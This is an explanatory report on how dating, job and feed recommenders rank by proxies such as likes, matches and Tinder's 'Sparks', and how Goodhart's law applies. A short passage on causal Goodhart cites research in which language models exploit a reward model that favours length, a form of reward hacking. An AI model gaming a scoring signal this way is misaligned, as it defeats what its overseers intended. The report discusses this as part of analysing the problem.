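# Do matching algorithms on platforms optimise proxies that differ from the goal?

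## What are the goal and the proxy when a platform matches people?

Dating apps, job boards and content feeds all depend on recommender systems, which choose which people or items each user sees, and in what order. They usually rank by actions that the platform can record, such as a like, a job application or a click. Users want a partner, a suitable job or something they will be glad they read, and the platform seldom finds out whether they got it. Researchers in economics, computer science and AI safety have studied this gap between recorded actions and what users want, often to find out whether ranking by those actions helps or hurts users.

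Dating and hiring are forms of two-sided matching, in which both parties must agree. This adds a difficulty that feeds don't have, since only the viewer has to like a video. A person recommended on a dating app has to like the user back and be using the app at around the same time.

### From a profile to a relationship

Daniel, an invented user, joins a dating app hoping for a lasting relationship. The app shows him the profile of Ruth, also invented, and he can skip it or send a like. Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations*, describe the steps on CoupLink, a Japanese dating service that has had more than 1.5 million users. The platform recommends Ruth to Daniel, Daniel logs in, he likes her, Ruth logs in, and she likes him back. Sekiya and colleagues call the result a "date", although the two have not met. It is usually called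 a match, which means that two users have liked each other and can now exchange messages. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a similar sequence on a Japanese platform with millions of members, where a woman who receives a like either accepts the match or answers "sorry", and chat opens only after she accepts.

The platform records each of these steps, and it can record inaction too. Hinge, an American dating app, warns users that if they skip a profile too quickly, its system may treat the person shown, and others like them, as unsuitable. Messages also pass through the platform's servers, so it can count them. Sekiya and colleagues tracked what happened on CoupLink, from likes to messages, for two weeks after each recommendation.

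Once Daniel and Ruth swap phone numbers, they can arrange a date by text, and the app records less of what happens between them. Hinge's founder, Justin McLeod, complained in VentureBeat's *Hinge now wants to know how your date went* that dating apps could track people only as far as the match, that most matches never became dates, and that the companies had no idea how the dates went. In 2018, Hinge began asking its users. Hinge's *What is We Met* explains that a few days after two users exchange numbers, the app asks whether they went on a date and whether the other person is the type they would like to see again. If Daniel says he does not want a second date, Hinge takes that into account in what it recommends to him next. Hinge therefore records a meeting only if someone reports it, and it does not ask whether the two are still together a year later.

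Many Tinder matches never lead to a meeting. Grøntvedt, Bendixen and colleagues (2019), in *Hook, Line and Sinker*, surveyed 269 Norwegian students who were current or former Tinder users. The men reported 111 matches on average and the women 124, but both groups had met only about two people each on average, or one for every 57 matches. Students went to about one in five of these meetings with an interest in a long-term relationship, so there were roughly 290 matches for each meeting of that kind. That ratio partly reflects what the students wanted, since some were not looking for a relationship at all. The students were all under 30 and at one university, and those who had deleted the app were estimating from memory. A larger survey by Timmermans and Courtois (2018) also found that many users never meet a match, with fewer than half of 1,038 Belgian Tinder users ever having met another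 user offline.

Many people who use dating apps do form relationships through them. In *The Public and Online Dating 2026* (2026), a survey by the American polling firm SSRS, half of the 772 respondents who had ever used a dating site or app had been in a committed relationship with someone they met that way. The software handles individual matches, and few of those lead to a relationship, but a person can go through hundreds of matches and need only one to work.

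### The basic terms

The goal is the outcome the system is supposed to bring about for its users. For Daniel, it is a lasting relationship. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for the goal, such as a match or a message. The target is the quantity a ranking algorithm is built to maximise, and it is usually a proxy.

A platform can track many proxies while its ranking maximises only one. CoupLink's existing recommender estimates the chance that each pair will match and shows each user the people with the highest chances, so its target is matches. Messages, which come after a match, are also a proxy for what users want, but the ranking does not maximise them. Companies use the term "proxy" too. In a call with investors about its results for the end of 2025, Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, described Sparks, Tinder's count of users in back-and-forth conversations, as "a strong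 proxy for real connection".

Two further terms, engagement and utility, come mostly from research on feeds. Engagement means recorded use of a platform, such as clicks, likes, comments, messages and viewing time. Utility means how much a user values an outcome, whether or not the platform records it. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, argue that engagement is evidence of value but not the same as value. A user may reply to a post because it made them angry, or click on an item only to find out what it is. Collecting more clicks therefore can't determine what the system should value. The designer has to decide that before asking which signals are evidence of it.

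### Why platforms use the early stages

Early actions, such as likes, are much more frequent than lasting relationships. Daniel may give a model that predicts likes dozens of examples in an evening, one for each profile he looks at, but he would give a model that predicted lasting relationships perhaps one success in several years.

Proxies such as likes are also quick to measure. If engineers change the ranking on Monday, they can compare the number of likes by the end of the week. To learn whether the change produced relationships that lasted a year, they would have to wait more than a year. By then, they would have changed the software many times, and new members would have replaced much of the membership.

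Likes are also easier to record than relationships. The app logs likes automatically, but to learn about a relationship the company has to ask, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't. If Daniel stops opening the app, the company can't tell from his account whether he met someone or gave up. Even a truthful report of a failed relationship is weak evidence about the quality of the recommendation, because so much else happened between the two people afterwards.

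*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) gives the same explanation for recommender systems in general. Most systems maximise clicks, purchases or viewing time because utility is hard to measure and there has been little concerted effort to measure it.

Job boards and feeds have similar stages. Sekiya and colleagues note that CoupLink's process closely resembles that of job platforms.

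| | Dating app | Job board | Content feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | A profile | A vacancy | A post or video |
| First recorded action | A like | A click, then an application | A click or a like |
| Answer from the other side | A like in return, which makes a match | A reply from the employer | None needed |
| Later recorded use | Messages | Messages, invitations to interview | Replies, shares, viewing time |
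| Mostly unrecorded | Meetings, and what follows them | Interviews, the offer, the first months of work | What the user thought of it afterwards |
| Goal | The relationship or company the user wanted | A suitable job | Time well spent |

Which stages a platform records depends on its business. A freelance marketplace that handles contracts and payments has a record of each hire, while a job board that only passes on applications usually does not. On a feed, the user's experience takes place on the platform within minutes, but the platform cannot directly observe whether the user found it worthwhile. A few buttons capture part of that judgement, such as Twitter's "See less often", which Milli and colleagues used as their strongest sign that a user did not value a post.

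### Goodhart's law

The usual name for what can go wrong here is Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary policy. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, an adviser to the Bank of England, wrote that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, a central bank might notice that some measure of the money supply moves with the economy and try to steer the economy by controlling that measure. But financial institutions can easily devise new kinds of asset (McIntyre 2000), and once they do, the old relationship no longer holds.

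The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, following an earlier essay by Keith Hoskin, gave the idea its familiar wording in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Reference works such as FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, now quote her sentence as the law itself.

Goodhart's wording is the more careful of the two. A regularity that tends to collapse may do so slowly or only in part, and the law, which has several forms with different mathematics, does not by itself give the rate. It also doesn't imply that the goal gets worse. Suppose that, before any software ranked profiles, a returned like was a fairly good sign that two people suited each other. Software that selects for returned likes will also pick people who like nearly everyone back. For Daniel, the average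 match then becomes weaker evidence that he and the other person suit each other, but he may still be better off than he was with no recommendations.

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, call this a misspecified objective. The system maximises the quantity its designers specified, but the outcome differs from what they intended. Recommender systems are convenient for studying this problem because they already operate on very large numbers of people, and because a company can change the target for some of its users and compare the results. Besbes and colleagues describe a "misalignment" between engagement and utility, and cite several earlier papers on it, including one from 2021 by Jonathan Stray and colleagues. A program can have the wrong target even if it only predicts likes and sorts profiles by the prediction, with no aims of its own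 and no understanding of relationships.

### Whose goal?

A ranking that suits Daniel can be a nuisance to Ruth, who may be looking for something different or may already have more likes than she can answer.

The company also has goals, and Sekiya and colleagues describe CoupLink's, broadly, as getting as many matches as possible among the largest number of users. By that standard a match is the goal itself, and it becomes a proxy only when the standard is what Daniel or Ruth wanted. Sekiya and colleagues recognise this when they call the match "only an intermediate outcome". Tinder tells its users that it wants them to have meaningful connections and ultimately to meet in real life. On the same page, it describes regular use of the app as the most important part of its algorithm.

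Society has an interest in who pairs up with whom and in how many people are lonely. Companies sometimes claim credit for improving these outcomes. Tinder's page links the app to a rise in interracial marriages since its launch, but the only evidence it gives is the timing.

The rest of this report judges matching algorithms by the user's own goal. In a two-sided market, Ruth and Daniel are both users, so her goal counts as well as his. Dating companies invite this standard when they advertise, and unlike a social goal, it does not require deciding what pattern of couples would be best for a country.

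Users do not all want the same thing, however. In SSRS's *Online Dating 2026* (2026), 58% of people who had used a dating site or app said their main reason was to find an exclusive romantic partner, and 20% said they wanted something fun or interesting to do. Another 8% named casual sex, 4% platonic connections and 4% a boost to their self-esteem. Women were more likely than men to name fun (24% against 17%) and men were more likely to name casual sex (12% against 2%), though an exclusive partner was the most common answer in every major demographic group. Many of these answers are recollections, since 44% of respondents had last used an app more than five years earlier.

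The quality of a proxy therefore depends on the user. For someone who wants a boost to their self-esteem, a match may be most of what they want from the app. For someone passing the time, an amusing conversation is a success even if it leads nowhere. For Daniel, the match and the conversation are early steps towards something that usually doesn't happen. A ranking that maximises matches for all of them will be close to the goal for some and far from it for others, and an average over all users will hide the difference.

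### Three claims that need different evidence

Critics of dating apps often treat three separate claims as if each followed from the last: the app ranks by likes, the app keeps people single, and the company wants them single.

The claim that the target differs from the goal is about a platform's design, and checking it requires a description of what the ranking maximises and some knowledge of what users want. For CoupLink, both the ranking rule and the status of a match are documented, and the claim holds for any user who wants more than a match. Tinder and Hinge publish lists of what their systems take into account, but these are weaker evidence because a list of inputs does not show the exact quantity that the ranking maximises.

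A gap between the target and the goal is not enough to establish that maximising the target causes harm to the goal. Daniel cannot meet Ruth through the app without matching with her first, so more matches could well mean more relationships. The claim also needs a comparison. Harm might mean that users do worse than they would under another ranking, or worse than they would with no app, and an app could do the first kind of harm without the second. The best evidence is a field experiment, in which some users or areas of a working platform get a different version and results are measured as close to the goal as possible. A mathematical model such as the one Besbes and colleagues built can show that maximising engagement harms users a great deal under stated assumptions, but not that the assumptions fit a particular app. Users' own verdicts are of limited help, because users cannot say how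 they would have fared with a different ranking. In the SSRS survey, 33% said that dating apps had had a mostly positive effect on their dating and relationships, 20% a mostly negative one, and 47% neither.

Showing that the company intends the harm would require evidence of what managers knew, what alternatives they had and why they chose as they did. Internal documents or testimony could provide it, for instance a record that a team found a ranking that produced more relationships and that executives dropped it to protect revenue. Poor results alone could not, because engineers who want their users to find partners lack the same data as engineers who don't care. Good intentions also wouldn't show that a ranking works. Hinge states that word of mouth from happy couples is vital to its success, which would give it a commercial reason to want relationships to form, but this doesn't establish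 that its ranking causes more of them.

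## What do matching platforms measure, and how does a measure become a ranking?

A recommender system ranks profiles by scoring each one. On a dating app, engineers usually pick a recorded event, such as a returned like, and train a model to estimate how likely it is for each pair of users. The app then sorts profiles by these estimates, which makes the event the ranking's target. Most of the remaining work is improving the estimates and deciding what to do when the same person tops many users' lists. A company can therefore change its model and its target largely independently.

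### How CoupLink scores a pair

CoupLink's rule is unusually well documented, because Sekiya and colleagues worked with the platform and published it. After CoupLink recommends Ruth to Daniel, four things have to happen before they match, and its models estimate a probability for each. The login rate is the chance that a user opens the service, and Daniel and Ruth each have one. The like rate is the chance that Daniel likes Ruth, given that he has logged in. The relike rate is the chance that Ruth likes him back, given that he has liked her and she has logged in. Multiplying the four gives what Sekiya and colleagues call the dating rate:

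dating rate = Daniel's login rate × his like rate for Ruth × Ruth's login rate × her relike rate for him

Estimating each of these is a yes-or-no prediction problem. A model for likes learns from past cases where a man saw a woman's profile and either liked her or didn't, and from what the platform knows about both people. For a new pair, it produces a number between 0 and 1. The relike model has a narrower set of examples to learn from, because Ruth can return a like only from a man who sent one, so the data don't include her opinion of men who passed over her profile.

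When each probability in a chain assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the usual way to combine them is to multiply. The rule simplifies one step by using the same login rate for Ruth whether or not someone has just liked her, although a notification about a new like may well bring her back to the app.

Suppose CoupLink is choosing between Ruth and a third invented user, Clara. Daniel is much more likely to like Clara, but Clara rarely likes anyone back.

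| | Daniel likes her | She likes him back | Product of the two | Her login rate | Product including her login rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.9 | 0.0225 |
| Ruth | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Clara ranks first by likes, but Ruth leads by a wide margin when the ranking uses returned likes. Including login rates puts Clara slightly ahead again, because she opens the app nearly every day and Ruth opens it about one day in four. Daniel's own login rate doesn't change the order of his list, since it multiplies every woman's score by the same amount. It matters only when the system compares pairs with different men, for instance to decide which of them should see Ruth.

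CoupLink then shows each man a list of the women with the highest dating rates, up to a fixed number. Sekiya and colleagues assume in their model that he looks at everyone on this list and nobody else. If Daniel's list had room for one more person, the difference between 0.0225 and 0.02 would determine whether he saw Ruth.

The rule also fills each man's list separately. A woman who logs in daily and returns most likes will score high with many men, so she can appear on the lists of far more men than she has time for. Sekiya and colleagues designed and tested a replacement to address this.

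All four probabilities describe actions on the platform. CoupLink's rule would rank two women with the same relike rate equally, even if one likes men back because she hopes to meet them and the other likes them back but never writes.

### RECON, Elo scores and Gale-Shapley

A platform can also take both sides into account without multiplying probabilities. Sekiya and colleagues trace two-sided scoring rules to work published in 2010 by Luiz Pizzato and colleagues, whose system, RECON, recommended people on an online dating site. RECON inferred Daniel's taste from the women he had written to. If six out of ten of them were non-smokers, a non-smoking woman would score 0.6 on that attribute, and her average score across all the attributes in her profile would be her compatibility with him. RECON computed his compatibility with her in the same way, from the messages she had sent, and combined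 the two scores, x and y, using the harmonic mean, 2xy / (x + y).

The harmonic mean is low whenever either score is low, and it penalises one-sided interest more heavily than a product does. For example, if one pair has scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and another has 0.25 and 0.3, the products are 0.09 and 0.075, so the one-sided pair ranks first. The harmonic means are 0.18 and 0.27, so the more balanced pair ranks first. If the scores are probabilities, the product estimates how often a match will happen, and engineers can check it by counting matches. The harmonic mean builds in a judgement that balanced interest is worth more, and doesn't estimate how often any event happens. That judgement may be sensible, but engineers can't confirm it by counting matches.

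Tinder's early system instead gave each user a hidden desirability score, as the company confirmed in 2016. The score was similar to the ratings Arpad Elo devised for chess players. In chess, the expected result for a player rated A against one rated B is 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), and the winner gains more points when their expected result was low. In dating, a like would count as a win for the person whose profile was shown. If Ruth has a rating of 1,400 and the viewer has 1,600, her expected result is about 0.24. With a step size of 32 points, which is common in chess, a like would raise her rating by about 24 points and a skip would lower it by about 8. Tinder kept the details of its system private, so these numbers only illustrate the method.

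An Elo score measures a person's general popularity, whereas a like rate is specific to a pair of people. If climbers like Ruth's profile and everyone else ignores it, her Elo score will be mediocre, and a system that shows people profiles with scores similar to their own may never introduce her to a high-scoring climber. The score doesn't directly measure whether two people will match, let alone whether they suit each other. In 2019 Tinder announced that it no longer relied on Elo and described it as outdated.

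Hinge took its best-known method from economics. In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a procedure, now called deferred acceptance, for pairing two groups whose members have ranked each other. Everyone on one side proposes to their first choice. Each person on the other side provisionally keeps the best proposal and turns down the rest. Those turned down propose to their next choice, and the process repeats until everyone on the proposing side is either matched or has no one left to ask. Suppose Daniel and another man, Tom, both prefer Clara to Ruth, and Clara prefers Tom to Daniel. Both men propose to Clara, she keeps Tom, and Daniel proposes to Ruth, who accepts. Daniel would still rather be with Clara, but she would rather stay with Tom. Gale and Shapley proved that the procedure always ends in a stable arrangement like this one, in which no two people prefer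 each other to the partners they have.

In 2018 Hinge introduced a daily suggestion called Most Compatible, which used a variant of the deferred acceptance algorithm. Hinge's members do not rank thousands of strangers, so the software has to infer their rankings from whom they have liked and skipped. Any stability in the result holds only for those inferred rankings. Stability also matters less for a suggestion than for a final assignment, because members can ignore a suggestion. Sekiya and colleagues make the same point about using deferred acceptance for recommendations. The rankings given to the algorithm matter more. In their simulations, deferred acceptance did much better with rankings based on the chance of a match than with rankings based on the chance of a like.

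Hinge now describes Most Compatible in more general terms, as a suggestion that takes into account both users' dealbreakers (preferences they have marked as essential), their recent activity and shared patterns in whom they tend to like. It says that several algorithms produce its recommendations overall, and that a deep-learning system it introduced in 2025 is better at predicting mutual compatibility. "Compatibility" here is a prediction from likes and other behaviour on the app.

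### Tinder's Sparks

Tinder has named its target more explicitly than most companies. Umoh (2026), in *Tinder revolutionized dating, then stopped innovating*, reports that Spencer Rascoff, who became chief executive of Match Group in February 2025 and of Tinder that July, asked employees what success looked like. Some had no answer, and others often gave the quarterly profit targets that the company had promised investors. Even designers and engineers judged their work by financial goals. Rascoff gave them a common measure, Sparks, based on conversations between users who have already matched.

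Match Group's *Q1 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) define Sparks as the number of users who take part in "six-way conversations", and Sparks Coverage as the percentage of users who have a Spark in a given period. DatingNews (2026) explains a Spark as a conversation that goes back and forth six or more times, and Umoh as one that reaches at least six back-and-forth exchanges. If an exchange means a message and its answer, which is the most natural reading, a Spark takes at least twelve messages. If each message counts separately, six are enough, three from each person. The published definitions do not settle which count is right. The difference matters because three messages each may get two users no further than greetings and a question about the weekend.

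The company's headline Sparks number counts people, though press accounts tend to describe a Spark as a conversation. The company's own figures support this reading. If Sparks are users who had such a conversation, and Coverage is their share of all users, then dividing the year-on-year change in Sparks by the year-on-year change in Coverage should give the year-on-year change in Tinder's user numbers. In March 2026, Sparks were 0.99 times their level a year earlier and Coverage was 1.06 times its level, which gives 0.99 / 1.06, or about 0.93, a 7% fall in users. Match Group separately reported a 7% year-on-year fall in monthly users for that month. The two earlier rows of the table, which use year-on-year figures from the same remarks and from Match Group's *MTCH Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), agree just as closely.

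| Period | Sparks | Sparks Coverage | Change in users implied by the two | Change in users reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | −11% | −1% | −10% | −10% (monthly users) |
| December 2025 | −5% | +4% | −9% | −9% (monthly users, fourth quarter) |
| March 2026 | −1% | +6% | −7% | −7% (monthly users) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | −4% | +2% | −6% | −4% (daily users) |
| July 2026 | −1% | +5% | −6% | −2.5% (daily users) |
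| August 2026 | +2% | +6% | −4% | −1% (daily users) |

A user with ten long conversations therefore appears to count the same as a user with one. The check also suggests that "up 6%" is a relative change, such as from 20.0% of users to 21.2%. Match Group reports these changes but not the share of users itself, so an outsider can't tell from them whether 5% or 50% of Tinder users have a Spark in a month.

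Coverage can rise without any improvement in the app. Imagine 100 users, of whom 20 have a Spark. If seven people who never got a conversation going leave, Coverage rises from 20% to 21.5%, a relative increase of 7.5%, though nobody who stayed is better off. That is larger than the 6% increase Tinder reported for March 2026, when it had 7% fewer users than a year earlier. August's figure is harder to explain this way, because more people had a Spark than a year earlier, even though the user base seems to have been smaller.

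### From a company measure to a ranking target

Staff can judge their work by a measure long before the ranking software maximises it. Rascoff said in a March 2026 speech, reported by DatingNews, that Tinder was optimising for sparks and not for swipes or likes. But until July, according to DatingNews, Tinder's recommendation systems balanced several objectives, including likes, retention and revenue. That month Tinder combined the systems into one, and in September its chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, said that "the only objective that our machine learning algorithms optimize on is sparks". He added that the new system did not yet cover every segment of Tinder's users.

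Rascoff described the new order as the one that maximises the chance that two users match and then go on to reach a Spark. This adds a link to a chain like CoupLink's:

chance of a Spark = chance of a match × chance that the match leads to a Spark

Suppose Daniel has a 0.08 chance of matching with Ruth, and one in ten such matches would lead to a Spark. His chance of a Spark with her is 0.008. He has only a 0.05 chance of matching with another woman, but three in ten of those matches would lead to a Spark, which gives a 0.015 chance of a Spark. Ruth would therefore rank above the other woman by matches but below her by Sparks. Switching to a ranking by Sparks should move down people who match readily and then don't write, whom CoupLink's rule cannot distinguish from the rest.

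The ranking may still differ from the headline figure, which is the number of users with a Spark. If a system scores each pair by its chance of a Spark, a popular user's tenth long conversation counts as much as the first, even though it does not raise the headline figure. To maximise that figure, Tinder would have to favour people who have not had a conversation yet. Rascoff describes a system that scores pairs, although Tinder may make adjustments that he did not mention.

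It is too early to say how much effect the July change had. Growth in Coverage rose from 2% in the second quarter to 6% in August, but it had also been 6% in March, under the old system. Rascoff gave part of the credit to Events, a feature that lists local activities users can attend, and to other social features. By September, Tinder had more daily users than a year earlier for the first time in three and a half years, according to Quartr's *Match Group Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026). These are all before-and-after comparisons, so they cannot separate the effect of the ranking from that of everything else that changed.

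An earlier test has a similar weakness. Tinder tried several product changes together in Australia, under the name Project Aurora, but Australia did no better than the world as a whole. The yearly fall in Sparks there shrank from 14% in December 2024 to about 8% in December 2025, which Rascoff presented to investors as a reason for confidence. Worldwide, the fall shrank from 11% to 5% over the same twelve months, also six percentage points, and Coverage improved slightly more than in Australia. This does not show that the Australian changes failed, because Tinder was changing the app in other countries too.

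### Why Match Group chose Sparks

Match Group's argument for Sparks is mostly about keeping users. On its earnings call for the end of 2025, the company said its data indicated that Sparks drive retention, that retention steadies the number of monthly users, and that this steadiness supports revenue. In its remarks for the first quarter of 2026, it added word of mouth and described the connection as a belief. Those remarks define retention as the share of existing users still active after 30 days.

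If Daniel meets Ruth through a Spark and they both delete the app three weeks later, retention falls, though word of mouth from happy couples could make up for this. Match Group's evidence that Sparks predict continued use would be equally strong if people stayed only because they enjoyed chatting, so it is evidence about engagement and doesn't show that Sparks lead to relationships.

Umoh reports that Tinder analysed millions of messages and found that conversations that reached the threshold were more likely to lead to flirting and plans to meet in person. This makes a Spark a better sign of interest than a match alone. But some of the association is close to automatic, because a longer conversation has more room for a plan. Two people who get on well will also talk longer and be keener to meet, so the finding doesn't establish that getting more pairs to write six times would produce more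 dates. Not all plans lead to meetings, so a more useful figure would be the share of Sparks that end in a date, compared with the share for matches that never became Sparks.

The threshold also misses some successes. If Daniel and Ruth agree on a café after two messages each, or move to another messaging service before reaching the threshold, Tinder records a match but no Spark.

Sparks and matches can give quite different impressions of the same app. Umoh reports that Tinder's matches were up 14% on the year in the autumn of 2026, far more than the 2% rise in Sparks for August. One figure counts matches and the other counts people, and they may not cover the same months, so the gap does not directly measure wasted matches. But a team judging its work by matches would have thought it was doing much better than a team judging the same work by Sparks.

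### Hinge's "great dates"

Match Group says Hinge aims to help users "get out on great dates", which is closer to what its users want. Since dates happen off the app, the teams that build Hinge need other measures from week to week.

One of these is contact exchange, which Hinge records when two users send each other their phone numbers. In 2025 Match Group told shareholders that Hinge's new recommendation algorithm had raised matches and contact exchanges by about 15%. Swapping numbers comes after matching and usually means that two people are thinking of meeting. Contact exchange also counts as successes some pairs that Tinder's Sparks would miss, such as two people who swap numbers after four messages.

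Hinge's claims about dates must rest on inference. In an interview with Fortune (2024), Justin McLeod, then Hinge's chief executive, said the app was setting up "a date every two seconds". That would be 43,200 a day, or nearly 16 million a year. The figure has to come from exchanged phone numbers, users' answers when the app asks about their dates, or an estimate that combines the two. Some of the dates that were set up may not have happened.

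The results that Match Group reports for individual features are often further from the aim. Date Ideas lets a user propose an activity and a time at the outset. In early 2026 the company said the feature was going well, citing its adoption by nearly 9% of users in the test and excitement on social media. Signals gives a badge to users who complete their profiles, answer messages and hold what Hinge considers meaningful conversations. Match Group said that early results showed better "dating outcomes", but did not define the term. Date Ideas could eventually supply a better measure than any of these, because the app records when a user agrees to a particular meeting, such as drinks on Thursday.

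### Do AI matchmakers change the target?

In 2025 and 2026 dating companies began to advertise artificial intelligence as a matchmaker. Marketplace's *Dating apps are refocusing in hopes of regaining users* (2026) lists AI matchmakers, live events and premium subscriptions as the industry's main hopes for winning users back. Dating apps already used machine learning to recommend people, so a system advertised as AI does not necessarily have a new target. It might use more information about Daniel to predict likes and messages, as before, or it might select for a different outcome.

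Chemistry, Tinder's version, mainly gives the system more data. According to IBTimes UK's *Tinder's Answer to Dating App Burnout* (2026), users can let it scan the photographs on their phones to infer their personality, lifestyle and interests. Tinder tested it in Australia and New Zealand and extended it to the United States and Canada in March 2026. If Daniel's phone is full of mountain photographs, the system may be better at predicting that he and a keen hiker will have a long conversation, but Tinder's ranking still selects for long conversations.

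Each prediction matters more with Chemistry. IBTimes UK contrasts Chemistry's curated recommendations with an unfiltered queue of profiles. If the model underrates a woman, Daniel may still reach her profile in a long queue by swiping, but he may never see her if Chemistry leaves her out of its selection.

Bumble has announced what sounds more like a change of target. Its chief executive, Whitney Wolfe Herd, told investors in August 2026 that the company was moving away from "optimizing for swipe speed and velocity" and towards fewer and more considered signals (Fortune, 2026). If Bumble's ranking did favour fast swiping, dropping that would matter a good deal. But a model learns from signals, and collecting better ones does not determine what it should maximise.

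Grindr, an app mainly for gay and bisexual men, lets users message each other without matching first, so the natural event to predict is a reply rather than a returned like. This was already true before Grindr began selling its AI features in a premium subscription called Edge. Charging for better recommendations changes who receives them, but the system can keep predicting replies.

Newer services have more freedom because they have no swiping to preserve. Known, an American start-up, has an AI system interview new members aloud and then propose introductions, aiming to get them to meet in person soon. The interview provides a new source of data, and the introduction could also provide a new target, because a service that helps set a time and place can record whether both people agreed to the date and rank by that. Members who agree to a date may still not turn up or not enjoy it, but agreeing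 to meet is several steps further along than a like.

McLeod left Hinge at the end of 2025 to found Overtone, which has backing from Match Group and plans to use AI and voice tools. SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)* (2026) reported that Overtone promised to eliminate the usual features of dating apps, and called the plan vague. If Overtone drops profiles to like or skip, it will lose the largest source of examples that existing rankings learn from. Its engineers would then have to predict another event, such as an accepted introduction or a good report after a date. That would be more certain to change the target than adding a language model to an app that still has swiping. Overtone has not yet shown which event it would choose.

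In *Why an anxious AI romantic now drives Match Group's dating apps* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026), Rascoff said that people still want to be "in the driver's seat" when they decide whom to meet, and that AI would make the products work better. Under that plan, Daniel's likes and messages remain the evidence of success, and AI is used to predict them better.

Match Group also uses AI to predict what users will think of new features. Edgecliffe-Johnson describes "Abby", an invented 19-year-old whom Rascoff consults through a version of ChatGPT that the company has loaded with interviews, focus groups and research on young women. When he asked about a feature based on musical taste, the chatbot's response was that showing exact songs would feel too personal. Such responses can help a designer notice an objection, but they are another proxy, further from real users than a survey would be.

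### Where the disclosures stop

CoupLink's scoring rule is public because economists studied the service and wrote it out as an equation. Tinder has named the event its main ranking maximises, and explained it in outline. Hinge has named an aim and listed some of the information its algorithms use. Given the predicted probabilities, someone could in principle reconstruct Daniel's list of profiles on CoupLink, but not on Tinder or Hinge.

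Outsiders also do not know exactly how payment affects rankings. Hinge's most expensive subscription, HingeX, cost nearly $300 a year when Fortune interviewed McLeod, and offered "enhanced recommendations" and a promise of access to the user's type. Paying users get better predictions, better positions on other people's lists, or both, and each would have a different effect on people who do not pay. Tinder has said that revenue used to be one of the objectives in its ranking, but not how much weight it had against likes and retention. Without the weights, an outsider cannot work out how often the old system would have shown Daniel a more profitable profile instead of one he was more likely to match with.

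The companies have also published little about how well one stage predicts the next. Judging Sparks as a proxy for meeting would require the share of users with a Spark who went on a date, and then the share of dates that led to something the users wanted. Tinder would have to ask its users about their dates, as Hinge already does. Match Group could compare how often Hinge users reported a date after conversations that reached six exchanges and after conversations that stopped sooner. Hinge's members want different things from Tinder's, so the result would not apply exactly to Tinder, but it would be the first direct estimate of how often a conversation of that length leads to a meeting.

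## Why can maximising a measure that tracks the goal defeat the goal?

If Match Group published the missing figures and they showed that Sparks lead to far more dates than other matches do, that would establish Sparks as a good proxy for dates only among the conversations that Tinder users have today. A ranking that maximises Sparks changes who talks to whom, so the old figures may be a poor guide to the new conversations. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risks from AI, makes this point formally. Even if a proxy and a goal are positively correlated in one set of cases, the policy that maximises the expected proxy need not maximise the expected goal.

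How much maximising the measure harms the goal depends on why the two diverge. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Regressional Goodhart happens whenever a proxy is imprecise, because selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise them. If an app estimates how well each woman suits Daniel, the woman at the top of his list ranks first partly because she suits him and partly because the app has overrated her. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

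Extremal Goodhart happens when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship between the measure and the goal. Among ordinary matches, a pair who have exchanged 20 messages may well be keener to meet than a pair who have exchanged five, but a pair who have exchanged 2,000 may be pen pals with no plan to meet. Sometimes the model is wrong, for instance when engineers fit a straight line to a curve that only looks straight over the range they have seen. In other cases the relationship itself changes beyond some point.

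Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. Suppose couples who get on well write more messages. An app that offers its users ready-made questions will get more messages too, but nobody will get on any better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example about language models. Informative answers may tend to be both long and good, so a scoring program may learn to reward length. Selecting answers with high scores then produces longer answers of the same quality.

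Adversarial Goodhart requires other people with their own goals. If prompt replies move a profile up Daniel's list, a scammer has a reason to reply promptly, and honest users may also change their behaviour to rank higher. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" here, named after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

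### The best of 1,000 candidates

The regressional form is the easiest to put into numbers. Let G be how well a woman suits Daniel, and let the app's score be M = G + error. Assume that G and the error are independent and each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. A woman with a G of 0 suits him about as well as the average woman on the app.

Variances of independent quantities add, so M has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average. The highest of 1,000 scores therefore averages about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6.

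G and the error have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of it. The woman with the top score has an expected G of about 2.3. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive a general formula for the goal's share of the score when selecting above a high threshold. If a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, the goal's share is (a + c) / (a + b + 2c). Here a and b are 1 and c is 0, so the share is one half.

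Selection has helped Daniel a lot, since a woman chosen at random would have an expected G of 0. An app that could observe G would have found him a match with a G of about 3.2. The top score of 4.6 is twice the G he can expect, even though the app's errors average zero over all 1,000 women. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) traces this to the optimizer's curse, a result by Smith and Winkler (2006) showing that choosing the highest of several unbiased estimates tends to pick an overestimate. A dating company should therefore expect its top recommendations to do worse than predicted, even if its model is right on average.

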